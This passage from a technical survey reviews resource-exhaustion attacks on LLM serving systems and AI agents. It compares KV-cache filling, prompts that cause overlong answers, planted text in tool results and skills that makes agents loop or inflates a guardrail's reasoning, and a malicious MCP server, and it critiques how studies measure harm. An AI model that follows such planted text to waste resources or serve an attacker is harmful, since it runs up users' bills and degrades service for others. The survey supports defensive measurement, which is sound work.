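Gu and colleagues think the study by Monteuuis and colleagues is strong evidence against the attacks' practical impact, but note that its conclusion about hardware is partly a calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes on artificial sets of boxes, then calculated how many boxes an attack would need to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds, rather than timing every attack on every platform. On a GPU, the detectors cannot propose enough boxes to exceed the limit. On a CPU, the result depends on the detector. YOLOv5 can pass up to 25,000 boxes to NMS, enough to take 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000 and stays below 500 milliseconds.

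One of the defences also censored the data, because it lowered the maximum number of detections that NMS may return from 300 to 10. The count under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the benign count of 5. But no attack could have scored above 10 under that limit, and NMS still had to process all the proposed boxes. The original attack papers had set the limit to 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications.

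We cannot extend the finding that these attacks are mostly harmless to language models, which have no NMS step. A detector's limit on boxes keeps the extra work to a few seconds at most, whereas a language model with a cap of 65,000 tokens and a TPOT of 50 milliseconds can write for 54 minutes. A cap on output tokens also differs from a cap on detections because each token the model does not write saves a generation step.

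EVADE's results on transfer have a closer parallel in language models, where attack prompts also often transfer poorly, although the results in *ThinkTrap* suggest that models fine-tuned on the same data may share a weakness. A language-model study on the scale of EVADE would have to test each attack across model families, caps and chat templates. Gu and colleagues describe published factors as properties of "an attack–model–configuration triple" and note that the original detector papers left out the settings that mattered most.

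## When does a longer answer slow other users?

An attack can multiply the length of a model's answers and still leave other users almost unaffected. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on vLLM, using an NVIDIA L40S card with 48 GB of memory and a batch size of 16. They mixed ordinary requests with prompts from LoopLLM, the attack that drives a model into repetition. When 50% to 75% of the requests were adversarial, benign users' time to first token rose by about 3% to 5.7%, and their time per output token rose by about 7%, or 5 milliseconds. They conclude that attacks on output length mostly slow the attacker's own requests.

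### Why batching protects other users

Continuous batching explains most of this result. A very long answer occupies one of the 16 places in the batch, and short requests keep passing through the other 15. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the extra wait that one attack request causes:

expected extra TTFT ≤ prefill time of the attack prompt / B

where B is the batch size. With a prefill time of 100 milliseconds and a batch size of 16, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds. The length of the attacker's answer does not appear in the formula.

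The formula holds only if the server has free memory and uses less than 1 − 1/B of its capacity, or about 94% for a batch of 16. Long answers alone can break the second condition. At a TPOT of 40 milliseconds, an 8,000-token answer takes 320 seconds, so three such requests per minute would occupy all 16 places on average. New requests would then queue even if most of the memory were free. The share of adversarial requests is therefore a poor measure of load unless a study also reports how many requests arrive and how long the answers are.

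Batched requests also compete for memory bandwidth, which is why TPOT rose. Wang and colleagues timed individual GPU operations and found that attention, which reads the KV cache, took longer as the cache filled, while operations that do not read the cache took about as long as before.

The card had plenty of memory for a batch of 16 requests. The roughly 27 GB left for the KV cache can hold about 184,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B, or 11,500 for each request. With short prompts and an output cap of 4,096 tokens, the requests could use little more than a third of that space.

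### What happens when the memory is full

vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. Before it admits the next one, the scheduler checks whether enough memory blocks are free. If there are too few, it stops there and does not look for a smaller request further back. One request that doesn't fit can therefore hold up everyone behind it, even if the GPU has arithmetic capacity to spare. The queue moves again only when the running requests free enough blocks, which can take a long time if most of them are writing very long answers.

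Running requests also need more memory as their answers grow. When no memory block is free, vLLM evicts a running request, typically the one it admitted last, and puts it at the front of the queue. So a benign request that has just started may be evicted while a long attack answer that began earlier continues.

Older versions of vLLM could copy the evicted request's cache to main memory and back. Newer ones discard the cache and later recompute it from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. For long texts, recomputation time can grow with the square of the length, although Wang and colleagues note that common optimisations reduce it in practice. One extra block of memory can trigger an eviction, and the server may then have to recompute the cache for a long answer.

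Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, to produce both effects. It takes up space in the shared KV cache, so that new requests have to queue and the server repeatedly evicts running ones. It works with any prompts that lead to long answers. The researchers tested one version with plain-language prompts and one with ExtendAttack, which replaces characters with codes the model has to decode.

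### Older attacks in the same comparison

The main comparison used one GPU, vLLM's default scheduling and simulated benign users whose requests arrived at random. The table shows the benign users' mean TTFT in seconds, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
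| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain language | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

With plain-language prompts, Fill and Squeeze raised the mean time to first token (TTFT) about 75-fold on Qwen3-8B and 742-fold on Gemma. Engorgio had almost no effect, but LoopLLM raised TTFT 12-fold on Qwen3-8B. ExtendAttack raised it more than 150-fold on the DeepSeek model, more than Fill and Squeeze did there with plain-language prompts. The LoopLLM and ExtendAttack results do not fit the claim that attacks on output length are largely ineffective.

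The eviction counts help explain the difference. On Qwen3-8B, the server evicted requests 1,104 times under LoopLLM and 538 times under ExtendAttack, but never under Engorgio. So the older attacks also filled the memory in some settings, and the protection Wang and colleagues found in their first test no longer applied.

Adding Fill and Squeeze to ExtendAttack, with the type of prompt unchanged, raised the mean TTFT a further 42-fold on Qwen3-8B and 10-fold on Gemma, but only 1.2-fold on the DeepSeek model. In a separate test on reasoning tasks, the mean TTFT on Qwen3-8B was 20.11 seconds with ExtendAttack alone and 27.65 seconds with Fill and Squeeze added.

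The number of evictions does not indicate how long people waited. On Gemma, LoopLLM caused 3,414 evictions and a mean time to first token of 3.46 seconds, while Fill and Squeeze with plain-language prompts caused only 1,367 evictions but a mean of 97.83 seconds.

Waits can also be very uneven, which the mean doesn't show. For LoopLLM on the DeepSeek model, the mean TTFT was 1.07 seconds, but the 99th percentile was only 0.56 seconds. Both figures can be correct only if the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 50 seconds on average. A few users might have given up during waits that long, though nearly all the others would have noticed little delay.

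TTFT also excludes the slower generation after the first token. Adding the mean TTFT to 200 times the mean TPOT gives a rough total for a 200-token answer on Qwen3-8B. That total is 7 seconds without an attack, 10 with Engorgio, 17 with ExtendAttack and 25 with LoopLLM. The two versions of Fill and Squeeze raise it to 50 and 72 seconds. Of the 17.5 seconds that LoopLLM adds, nearly 16 come from slower generation. Even Engorgio, which did not raise TTFT, makes the whole answer take over a third longer.

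### Other software, models and hardware

SGLang, another widely used serving program, sets aside memory for up to 4,096 future output tokens when it admits a request, so it can stop admitting requests while some memory is still empty. Engorgio had no effect on Gemma under vLLM, but it led to a mean TTFT of 201 seconds under SGLang. The mean was 267 seconds for LoopLLM and 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze.

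Wang and colleagues attribute these long waits to the way SGLang reserves memory for long answers. But their table of SGLang results has no baseline without an attack, and all four attacks on Gemma gave a TTFT of at least 175 seconds. SGLang reserves memory based on a request's output cap, not the actual length of the answer, so benign requests with a high cap may have caused part of the delay.

On Llama 3.1 8B, none of the attacks raised the time to first token. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's 8,192-token context limit and its tendency to stop early. They call the change in time per output token minimal, but LoopLLM raised this time by 78% and Fill and Squeeze raised it by 68%.

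Splitting the model across more GPUs also weakened Fill and Squeeze. At the same attack strength, using four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced TTFT, and using eight neutralised the attack. Space for the KV cache grows faster than the number of GPUs because the GPUs share one copy of the weights. With an 8-billion-parameter model, eight 48 GB GPUs leave about 330 GB for the cache, so an attacker would need roughly 12 times as many tokens in progress to fill it as with one GPU.

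Heavy benign traffic makes an attack easier because ordinary requests already occupy part of the cache. In tests based on real traffic records, Fill and Squeeze cost about 40% less when the server was busy. The slowdown also depends on what benign users send. On Qwen3-8B, the attack raised time to first token 76-fold when they sent short instructions but 41-fold when they had longer conversations.

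### ThinkTrap

*ThinkTrap* presents a search for attack prompts that needs only black-box access. The search represents a prompt as a short list of numbers, converts the list into text, measures the length of the answer, and then adjusts the numbers in the direction that gave longer answers. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, it did better than four older methods on most of the eight commercial and open models tested.

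Evidence of harm to a service comes from separate experiments on the researchers' own servers. In one, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters ran on four RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards. The researchers sent ten attack prompts per minute, with an output cap of 32,768 tokens. Memory use on the busiest card grew from under 4 GB to 8 GB. After the 80th prompt, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed or timed out.

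Each prompt kept the server working for about four minutes. At ten prompts per minute, about 40 would be in progress at once even if they did not slow each other down. The service used Hugging Face's Transformers library instead of a dedicated serving program such as vLLM. *ThinkTrap* does not mention continuous batching in its account of the test.

Lowering the output cap helped surprisingly little. The service behaved almost the same with a cap of 1,024 tokens as with no cap, still slowed down at 256, and remained stable only at 128. Ten answers per minute amount to just 43 tokens per second at 256 tokens each, and 21 at 128. If most answers reached the cap, the server's capacity must have been roughly in this range, and ten ordinary requests per minute with 256-token answers would probably have overloaded it too.

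A control run with ordinary prompts at the same rate would have settled this. The researchers also describe only attack traffic, so the measured waits may be the attacker's own rather than those of benign users.

Another experiment ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B accelerators with 64 GB each. The serving program processed requests in order of arrival. Even with a filter against repetitive text, the service collapsed after dozens of attack prompts. Lack of memory is a plausible cause. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB of the 512 GB, leaving 372 GB. A Llama model of this size, with 80 layers and 8 KV heads, needs about 328 KB of cache per token. The remaining memory could therefore hold the cache for about 1.1 million tokens, or about 35 answers of 32,768 tokens.

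The best-known figures come from *ThinkTrap*, whose conference slides report that attacks with five to ten prompts per minute cut throughput to about 1% of normal and increased TTFT up to 100-fold. The paper's introduction attributes these figures to a server with 16 Ascend accelerators, but neither of the experiments described above used that configuration.

### Chatter Attack

*Chatter Attack* optimises a short prefix to make a reasoning model begin its answer with a phrase of self-doubt. The search also favours prefixes that keep the model's attention on that phrase and leave it uncertain about each next token. On school mathematics problems, the average answer from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters grew from 424 to 13,346 tokens, with output capped at 16,384.

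The researchers then ran this model on vLLM with one NVIDIA A800 GPU and sent 20 requests per minute. When 10% of the requests were attacks, the time to first token (TTFT) rose two- to threefold, and generation speed fell from about 80 to less than 60 tokens per second.

A related experiment on defences shows that the delay was small in absolute terms. With 10% attack traffic and no defence, the average TTFT rose from 22.4 to 40.1 milliseconds, a difference few people would notice. The average number of running requests rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and the share of the KV cache in use from 0.1% to 17.3%. *Chatter Attack* calls a similar increase in running requests a backlog of pending requests, but running requests are already in the batch and no longer waiting to be admitted.

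### Do the findings conflict?

The contrast between "two to three times" and "3% to 5.7%" is largely due to different baselines. An extra 18 milliseconds raises a TTFT of 22.4 milliseconds by 79%. It would add only 12% to the benign TTFT of 150 milliseconds that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B in their main comparison.

| Experiment | Server | Attack traffic | KV cache | TTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
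| Wang and colleagues, first test | vLLM, L40S, batch size 16 | 50–75% of requests | No reported shortage | Up 3–5.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, LoopLLM on Qwen3-8B | vLLM, one L40S | 295 requests in total | Full at times, 1,104 evictions | 0.15 → 1.80 s |
| *Chatter Attack*, defence experiment | vLLM, one A800 | About 2 requests per minute, 10% of traffic | 17.3% in use | 22.4 → 40.1 ms |
| *ThinkTrap*, consumer cards | Transformers, four RTX 2080 Ti | 10 requests per minute | Exhausted after about 80 prompts | Requests failed or timed out |

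Together, the results suggest that long answers slow other users slightly while the server has free memory and room in the batch, and severely once either runs out. *Chatter Attack* offers some support for this in a single set-up. About two attack requests per minute filled roughly a sixth of the cache, so about 12 per minute, or 60% of the traffic, would fill it if use grew in proportion. The researchers observed severe congestion when they raised the attack share from 10% to 100%.

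The output cap affects how many attack requests it takes to reach that point. The L40S in the first test has room for about 45 answers of 4,096 tokens, 11 of 16,384 or five of 32,768. *ThinkTrap* used the highest cap of the three studies, on cards with much less memory, so the collapse it reports does not contradict the mild effect in the first test. That result also cannot show how a vLLM server with continuous batching would respond to the same prompts.

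### Slowdowns without long answers

Other users can suffer even when nobody asks for a long answer. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such cases by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. The tool varies the content, timing and overlap of valid requests. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, and developers have confirmed 10 of them.

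In one case on vLLM, valid requests from one client raised unrelated users' time to first token (TTFT) 1,361-fold and then stopped their answers altogether. The server kept running and reported no error. The shared routine that moves all requests forward was repeatedly kept from running, so even requests that vLLM had already admitted stalled. This differs from queue blocking, where requests wait behind a long one.

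The factor is large partly because Zhao and colleagues searched for faults with a model of only half a billion parameters, which normally responds very quickly. If its usual TTFT was 10 milliseconds, a 1,361-fold increase would mean a wait of about 14 seconds. Developers can fix a fault like this, but requests compete for memory even in a program without bugs.

The problem can also lie outside the model server. Many companies use a gateway, a program that distributes requests from several customers among several model servers. When a server returns certain errors, the gateway stops using it for a short time, called a cooldown, so that other customers don't run into the same fault. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooldown Landmines* that one customer's failed requests can trigger a cooldown for everyone, even if the servers could still answer other customers.

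In one test of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, the servers answered direct requests 3, 6 and 9 seconds after the attacker had stopped, but the gateway still turned the other customer away each time. Gao and colleagues then gave each customer a separate cooldown record for errors caused by rate limits. After the servers had recovered, none of the other customer's 60 requests went to a backup, compared with 54 before the change. But customers also made more attempts to use servers whose shared quota was exhausted.

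The attackers in these tests did not need unusual prompts or long answers. A benchmark that counts output tokens would miss both problems.

### From a slow model to a failed service

The formula for sequential stages from Gu and colleagues shows how much a slower model delays the whole request. If generation takes 30% of the normal time (f = 0.3) and becomes ten times slower (A = 10), then

A_total = 1 + f × (A − 1) = 1 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 3.7

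A request that normally takes 10 seconds then takes 37.

When the formula describes a benign user's request, A is the factor by which that user's own generation slows, not the factor by which the attacker's output grows. In the first test by Wang and colleagues, A was only about 1.07. Queue time is normally close to zero, so it is best added in seconds.

If the application has a deadline D and the request normally takes T, the request misses the deadline only if

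A > 1 + (D / T − 1) / f

If the normal time is 10 seconds, the deadline is 25 seconds and f is 0.3, generation must become more than six times slower to cause a failure. A tenfold slowdown is enough, but a fivefold slowdown only takes the total to 22 seconds.

Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine whether extra computation by a model causes a service failure. One is the share f, which an attacker can sometimes influence. AESOP, an attack on systems that combine several models, increased the number of arithmetic operations 117-fold when it targeted the most vulnerable single model and 2,407-fold when it targeted the route that inputs take through the system.

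It also matters whether the attack can slow the stage enough to use up the time left before the deadline. Suppose generation in the example above normally takes 3 seconds for 100 tokens. If an attacker lengthens the answer through a planted decoy and the cap is 500 tokens, generation takes at most about 15 seconds, so the request meets its deadline however good the attack is. TrackFlood, an attack on object tracking, ran into the same limit in practice. With small changes to the picture, it slowed the tracker measurably but caused no missed deadlines. It caused sustained misses only when the changes were four times as large.

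Existing caps and timeouts can also turn a delay into a different kind of failure. In *Chatter Attack*'s tests on school mathematics, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.4%. The researchers attribute such losses mainly to answers that reached the cap before giving a result. When AESOP's designers tested common defences, the system either lost most of its throughput or had to discard 96.7% of its data. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers or requests a limit cuts off.

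Effects can accumulate from one request to the next. SlowTrack, the attack on self-driving cars, raised the average number of objects in the tracker's memory from about 20 to 1,678, and each false object made later pictures slower to process. In a language model service, unfinished answers similarly build up in the KV cache. In *ThinkTrap*, consumer graphics cards handled dozens of prompts before running out of memory, so a test that stopped after 20 prompts would have missed this failure. Gu and colleagues suggest measuring the backlog and how long the system takes to recover after the attack ends.

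How users share a server determines whom a longer answer slows, so Gu and colleagues recommend measuring benign users' latency and goodput. Wang and colleagues measured latency for benign requests separately, while *Chatter Attack* reports averages for the whole server. Neither study reports goodput, so it is unclear how many benign requests finished within an acceptable time.

The effect also depends on how the application handles a late result. In driving simulations, SlowTrack led to crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car that stopped safely whenever its camera system fell behind would be unavailable but would not crash. A chatbot that retries after a timeout adds work to an already overloaded server, while one that switches to a smaller model may give a worse answer but still respond on time.

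## How should attacks on agents be measured?

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then either calls a tool, such as a search engine, or gives its final answer. The surrounding software, called the host, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. An attacker can therefore run up a large bill without making any single answer unusually long.

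An output cap applies to each call separately, so an agent that calls a model n times with a cap of M tokens can generate up to n × M tokens for one request. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a cap of 16,384 tokens. Under its attack, one model generated an average of 81,830 tokens per request, about five times the cap.

The input grows as well, because the model reads earlier tool results again at every later step. If the first call reads P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls read

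total input = N × P + N × (N − 1) / 2 × T

With P at 1,000 and T at 500, an agent reads 32,500 tokens over ten calls and 115,000 over twenty. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Persistent Billable State* and show the effect in a small experiment. They added 400 tokens of padding to the first of three tool results, and the agent read about 400 extra tokens on each of the next three calls. When they padded all three results, the excess rose from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so a user who saw only the answer would not have noticed the extra tokens.

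The extra work does not have to serve the user's task. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes LeechHijack, an attack that makes an agent run computations for the attacker while the agent's output still looks normal.

### Longer chains of steps

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attacker controls a tool server that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The altered server leads the agent to call the same tool repeatedly and write a long text each time, then returns the correct result. The researchers tested six models on 464 requests from the ToolBench and BFCL benchmarks, and ran the same requests with the unmodified servers for comparison.

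The headline factor of 658 comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, where average output rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens. On ToolBench, average output from Llama 3.3 70B rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens. That is a factor of only 315, although the attack added 43% more tokens than it did to Mistral Large. The lowest factor for any model and benchmark was 65.5. Each request needed only one tool, which helps explain the very short benign outputs. The factor leaves out input, such as the instructions and tool descriptions that the agent reads even in a benign run, so a factor of 658 does not mean the bill rose 658-fold.

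*Beyond Max Tokens* counts an attack as successful only if the agent still completes the task. On ToolBench, attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded by this measure for 96.2% of requests. Without an attack, the model completed the task for 98.1% of requests.

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts the steps an agent takes. The attack plants text in material the agent retrieves, so that the agent judges a finished task incomplete. Xu and colleagues tested eight models on 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Steps rose 3.57-fold on average and 25-fold at most, and tokens rose 3.93-fold on average. They did not measure whether the answers were correct, and they simulated the tools to keep conditions the same.

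The token factors that Xu and colleagues report add little information beyond the step counts. For each of the 48 combinations of model and method, the token factor is 1.10 times the step factor, apart from rounding. Separate measurements would almost certainly vary more, since models differ in how much they write per step and process more text in later steps, so the token factors appear to be calculated from the steps.

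### Extra work in coding agents

Coding agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. In *SKILLBLOAT*, Zheng and Chen (2026) rewrote skills so that the agent does extra checking, retrying and reporting but usually still completes the task. They tested 50 skills, each with one task, and counted input and output tokens together.

| Agent and model | Mean factor | Median | Maximum | Tasks completed, benign → attack |
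|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.31 | 4.89 | 71.59 | 76% → 80% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.42 | 4.02 | 21.49 | 90% → 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.15 | 6.10 | 75.86 | 86% → 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.01 | 4.36 | 26.39 | 94% → 88% |

These factors compare the best of about 20 attack runs per task with the mean of three benign runs, so lucky runs raise them. On GPT-5.5, the mean factor was 4.06 after the first 15 attempts and 6.01 after five more that used feedback from earlier runs. Five extra attempts without feedback raised it to 5.79, which is 89% of the gain with feedback.

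However, luck probably does not explain most of the amplification. When Zheng and Chen reused ten of the finished skills on new inputs with GLM-5, the skills kept an average of 92% of their original amplification factor.

The changes in completion rates are small. The drop from 94% to 88% on GPT-5.5 is three tasks out of 50, and the other three configurations completed slightly more tasks under attack than without it.

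### Paying again for old results

*Persistent Billable State* reports the highest factor in any of these studies, 14,293. This is the input of all calls in a session divided by the input of that session's first call, so it is not an amplification factor in the usual sense. The ten-call example above scores 32.5 by this measure without any attack.

The study also reports costs in dollars. At list prices, 69 attack sessions cost an average of $0.82 each and nine benign sessions an average of $0.014, a 59-fold difference, but the benign sessions had a different task. Another comparison used matched four-turn sessions and priced cached input separately. There, the attacks cost only 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the benign version.

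The matched comparison is fairer, but it omits the extra resources an attack uses by keeping the agent running for more steps. The number of steps can matter more than the size of each tool result. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine runs of the most direct attack ended within two turns, with a mean factor of 22.6 relative to the first call. An attack that began with small results and enlarged them later reached 385.7. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to use the same task in both conditions and let the agent decide when to stop.

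*Persistent Billable State* also tested hosts that delete or compress old tool results instead of keeping them all in full. Keeping them all cost 21% to 36% more. But when tasks depended on earlier results, agents completed only 2 of 12 with each of two providers if the host had deleted those results, compared with 10 with one provider and 11 with the other if it had compressed them. Measuring cost alone would therefore have made deletion look like a good defence.

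### Safety checkers and groups of agents

Some agents use a second model, called a guardrail, to check each action before they carry it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) plant text in web pages, files or messages to make the guardrail reason for much longer. Across eight models, its reasoning became 13 to 63 times as long as for benign text of the same length. Six older attacks, including Engorgio and OverThink, lengthened it by at most 20% on the one model used for that comparison.

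The study calls this "token amplification", but it measured length in characters. The factor also doesn't show how much text a model writes. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest factor, 63.4, with about 77,000 characters of reasoning per check. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 522,000 characters, but its factor was only 26.3 because it also reasons at length about benign text.

A longer check lengthens the whole task by a smaller factor, because the check is only one stage of it. But the delay can spread to other agents that share the same checker. In a test with four workers, one poisoned worker reduced throughput by 23.3%, and benign workers waited 113 to 146 seconds.

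*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of agents that send each other messages. In the attack, one agent receives an instruction that it keeps repeating and passing on, until other agents are stuck as well. The paper measured the share of blocked agents and the number of turns until that share peaked, averaging ten trials for each configuration.

In groups of ten, the attack blocked 30% to 92% of the agents, depending on the model and the agent software. The blocked share peaked after 1.9 turns in every case, so the turn count probably reflects how fast the software passes messages on rather than how susceptible the models are. Neither measure can be converted into tokens or money, because a blocked agent may repeat a short message or a long one.

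*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) looks for flaws in the agent software itself. Its tool, AgentDoS, analyses how an agent manages resources, then uses a language model to write requests that push the agent towards excessive resource use. It varies these requests, guided by partial information about how the program runs. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 widely used open-source agents tested. Fifteen have received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known security flaws. Counting flaws shows how common the problem is, but not how much damage each flaw can do.

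### Why a maximum is not an average

The table shows what each study counts. Only some of the results are averages.

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Result | Task completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Output tokens per request | Same request, unmodified tool server | 65.5–658×, averages per model and benchmark | Required for a success |
| Zheng and Chen | Input and output tokens per task | Mean of three benign runs | 5.42–10.15× on average, 75.86× at most | 80–92% |
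| Xu and colleagues | Steps | Same task without an attack | 3.57× on average, 25× at most | Not measured |
| *From Shield to Target* | Characters of reasoning per check | Benign text of the same length | 13–63× | 4 of 10 in a shopping test, 5 of 10 without an attack |
| *Persistent Billable State*, main test | Input tokens per session | The session's first call | 14,293× at most | Not part of the factor |
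| *Persistent Billable State*, matched test | Cost per session, with cached input priced separately | Benign session of four turns | 0.88–1.31× | All sessions finished |
| *CORBA* | Share of blocked agents | An older attack | 30–92% in groups of ten | Not measured |
| Luo and colleagues | Vulnerabilities | No baseline | 36 in 16 of 20 agents | Not applicable |

The maximum factor across tasks tends to rise as researchers test more tasks, even if the attack stays the same. Suppose 2% of all tasks reach a factor of 50. A study with 10 tasks has an 18% chance of including at least one such task, a study with 50 has a 64% chance, and a study with 200 has a 98% chance. The expected average factor is the same in all three studies.

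The word "maximum" can also refer to different things. SkillBloat's 75.86 is the factor for a single task. The 658 in *Beyond Max Tokens* is the highest of twelve ratios, each between two averages over a whole benchmark. Comparing either number with LoopTrap's average of 3.57 is a poor way to judge which attack is stronger.

One extreme task can also dominate an average. In the shopping test in *From Shield to Target*, the checker averaged 31,203 tokens per task under attack and 793 without it. But a single checkout task used 168,045 tokens, more than half the total for all ten tasks under attack. The other nine averaged about 16,000.

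The task with the highest factor may add less to the victim's bill than other tasks do. On GPT-5.5, SkillBloat's highest factor came from sorting the entries in a meditation log. The cost of that task rose from $0.21 to $5.41, an increase of $5.20, which is less than the average increase of $6.62 across all 50 tasks. The total bill rose 3.5-fold, from $133.34 to $464.31, while the mean token factor was 6.0, because large factors on cheap tasks pull up the mean.

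### One task's accounts

Token counts and costs also grow at different rates because providers often charge less for input they have recently processed. If a new call begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its stored KV cache for that text. Most of the text in an agent's calls is repeated this way.

Suppose an agent's first call reads 4,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the user's question. Each call writes 200 tokens and each tool result is 800 tokens, so every step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. Input tokens cost $5 per million and output tokens cost $30 per million, the prices Zheng and Chen use. The example also assumes that cached input tokens cost $0.50 per million, and it ignores any fee for storing the cache.

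| Model call | New input | Cached input | Output | Tokens so far | Bill so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0 | 200 | 4,200 | $0.026 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 9,400 | $0.039 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 15,600 | $0.053 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 200 | 22,800 | $0.067 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 200 | 116,400 | $0.197 |

The benign run finishes after four calls, and the attack extends it to twelve. Steps and output tokens triple, while total tokens grow 5.1-fold. The twelfth call handles about twice as many tokens as the fourth but costs only 29% more, because the extra tokens are all cached input. The bill therefore grows 3.0-fold, but without a discount for cached input it would grow 4.8-fold, from $0.134 to $0.642.

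All of these factors describe the same attack, so a study has to report new input, cached input and output separately. Readers can then calculate the bill at other prices. In SkillBloat's meditation task, the attacked run used 1,013,561 tokens and cost $5.41. If all the input was charged at full price, as the two listed prices suggest, only about 13,700 of those tokens were output. If 90% of the input had come from a cache at a tenth of the price, the run would have cost about $1.36.

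The cache can distort a comparison if only one run uses it. In the example, the factor would be 9.7 if only the benign run used the cache and 1.5 if only the attack run did. Running one condition straight after the other can cause this kind of imbalance. In an experiment on spending limits in *Persistent Billable State*, about 14% of the input came from the cache when a workflow ran for the first time. Under one of the two limits tested, the share rose to 43% when the same workflow had already run under the other limit. Researchers can start every run with an empty cache, or randomize the order and report the cached share.

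Token counts also omit the work that tools do. In SkillBloat's meditation task, commands rose from 3 to 28 and file edits from 0 to 10. A command might finish in milliseconds or occupy a processor for an hour, so an agent test should record each tool's running time and any fee for using it.

### Controls for an agent test

The agent should attempt the same tasks with and without the attack. Some of these tasks should normally take many steps, unlike the one-tool requests in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

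A step limit restricts the amplification factor much as an output cap does, so a study has to report the limit and the share of runs that reached it. The study should also test the limit on legitimate work. In *Persistent Billable State*, a limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps.

Spending limits involve the same trade-off. With a limit of $0.10, agents completed 13 of 24 legitimate workflows, and nine others stopped after nine of their ten milestones. When the limit could rise to $0.16 as the work progressed, agents completed 22. A host that checks spending only between calls can exceed the limit by the price of one call.

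Zheng and Chen limited each attacked task to twice its normal number of output tokens. With this limit, total tokens rose by only 24% to 39% over the benign baseline, but the agents completed just 48% to 68% of the tasks.

The tools must also stay the same, because a revised tool description or a different search result can change how many steps an agent takes. Simulated tools like LoopTrap's avoid this problem but leave out the delays and failures of real ones. Researchers who use live tools can record the tools' versions and save every result. They should also record which old results the host keeps and the model's settings. The records of the 243 main runs in *Persistent Billable State* omit the temperature, step limit, cache policy and price version, so nobody can repeat those runs exactly.

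Tests of attacks on agents need more repeated runs than tests on single answers, because one different choice early on can change all later steps. For one attack on Llama 3.3 70B in *Persistent Billable State*, the standard deviation across 11 runs was about three times the mean. The standard error was therefore 93% of the mean, and reducing it to 10% would take about 950 runs. Researchers who cannot do that many runs should publish the result of each one.

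Resource use and task success belong in the same table, because resource use can look low when an attack makes the agent give up early. One way to combine them is to divide total resource use by the number of completed tasks. In the shopping test in *From Shield to Target*, the checker used 1,586 tokens per completed task without an attack and about 78,000 with one. That is a 49-fold increase, compared with a 39-fold increase per attempted task.

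Even the number of tokens per completed task can mislead if a defence removes useful work. The researchers also tried a 30-second timeout that let the agent go ahead if the checker had not finished. With the timeout, the checker used only about 4,000 tokens per completed task, and the agent completed six of the ten tasks, one more than without an attack. But the checker timed out 17 times, and in the checkout task the agent submitted an unreviewed payment.

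## What does an attack cost, and who pays?

Studies of agents report the victim's bills. Attackers have expenses too, which affect whether an attack is worth attempting. Gu and colleagues want papers to report the threat model and the attacker's effort with every amplification factor. They consider this the most useful habit the field lacks, since most of the papers they survey report only the effects on the victim.

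### The attacker's expenses

An attacker pays once to find a prompt and again each time they send it, including the times it fails. If the search costs S, each attempt costs c, a share p of the attempts succeeds and the attacker achieves n successes, then

attacker's cost per success = S / n + c / p

Suppose a search takes 2,000 queries, each answer has 8,000 tokens, and output costs $1.50 per million tokens. The search then costs $24, not counting the price of the input. Each later attempt costs $0.012, or $0.048 per success if one attempt in four succeeds.

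| Successes | Search cost per success | Attempts per success | Total per success | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.40 | $0.048 | $2.448 | $24.48 |
| 1,000 | $0.024 | $0.048 | $0.072 | $72 |
| 100,000 | $0.00024 | $0.048 | $0.04824 | $4,824 |

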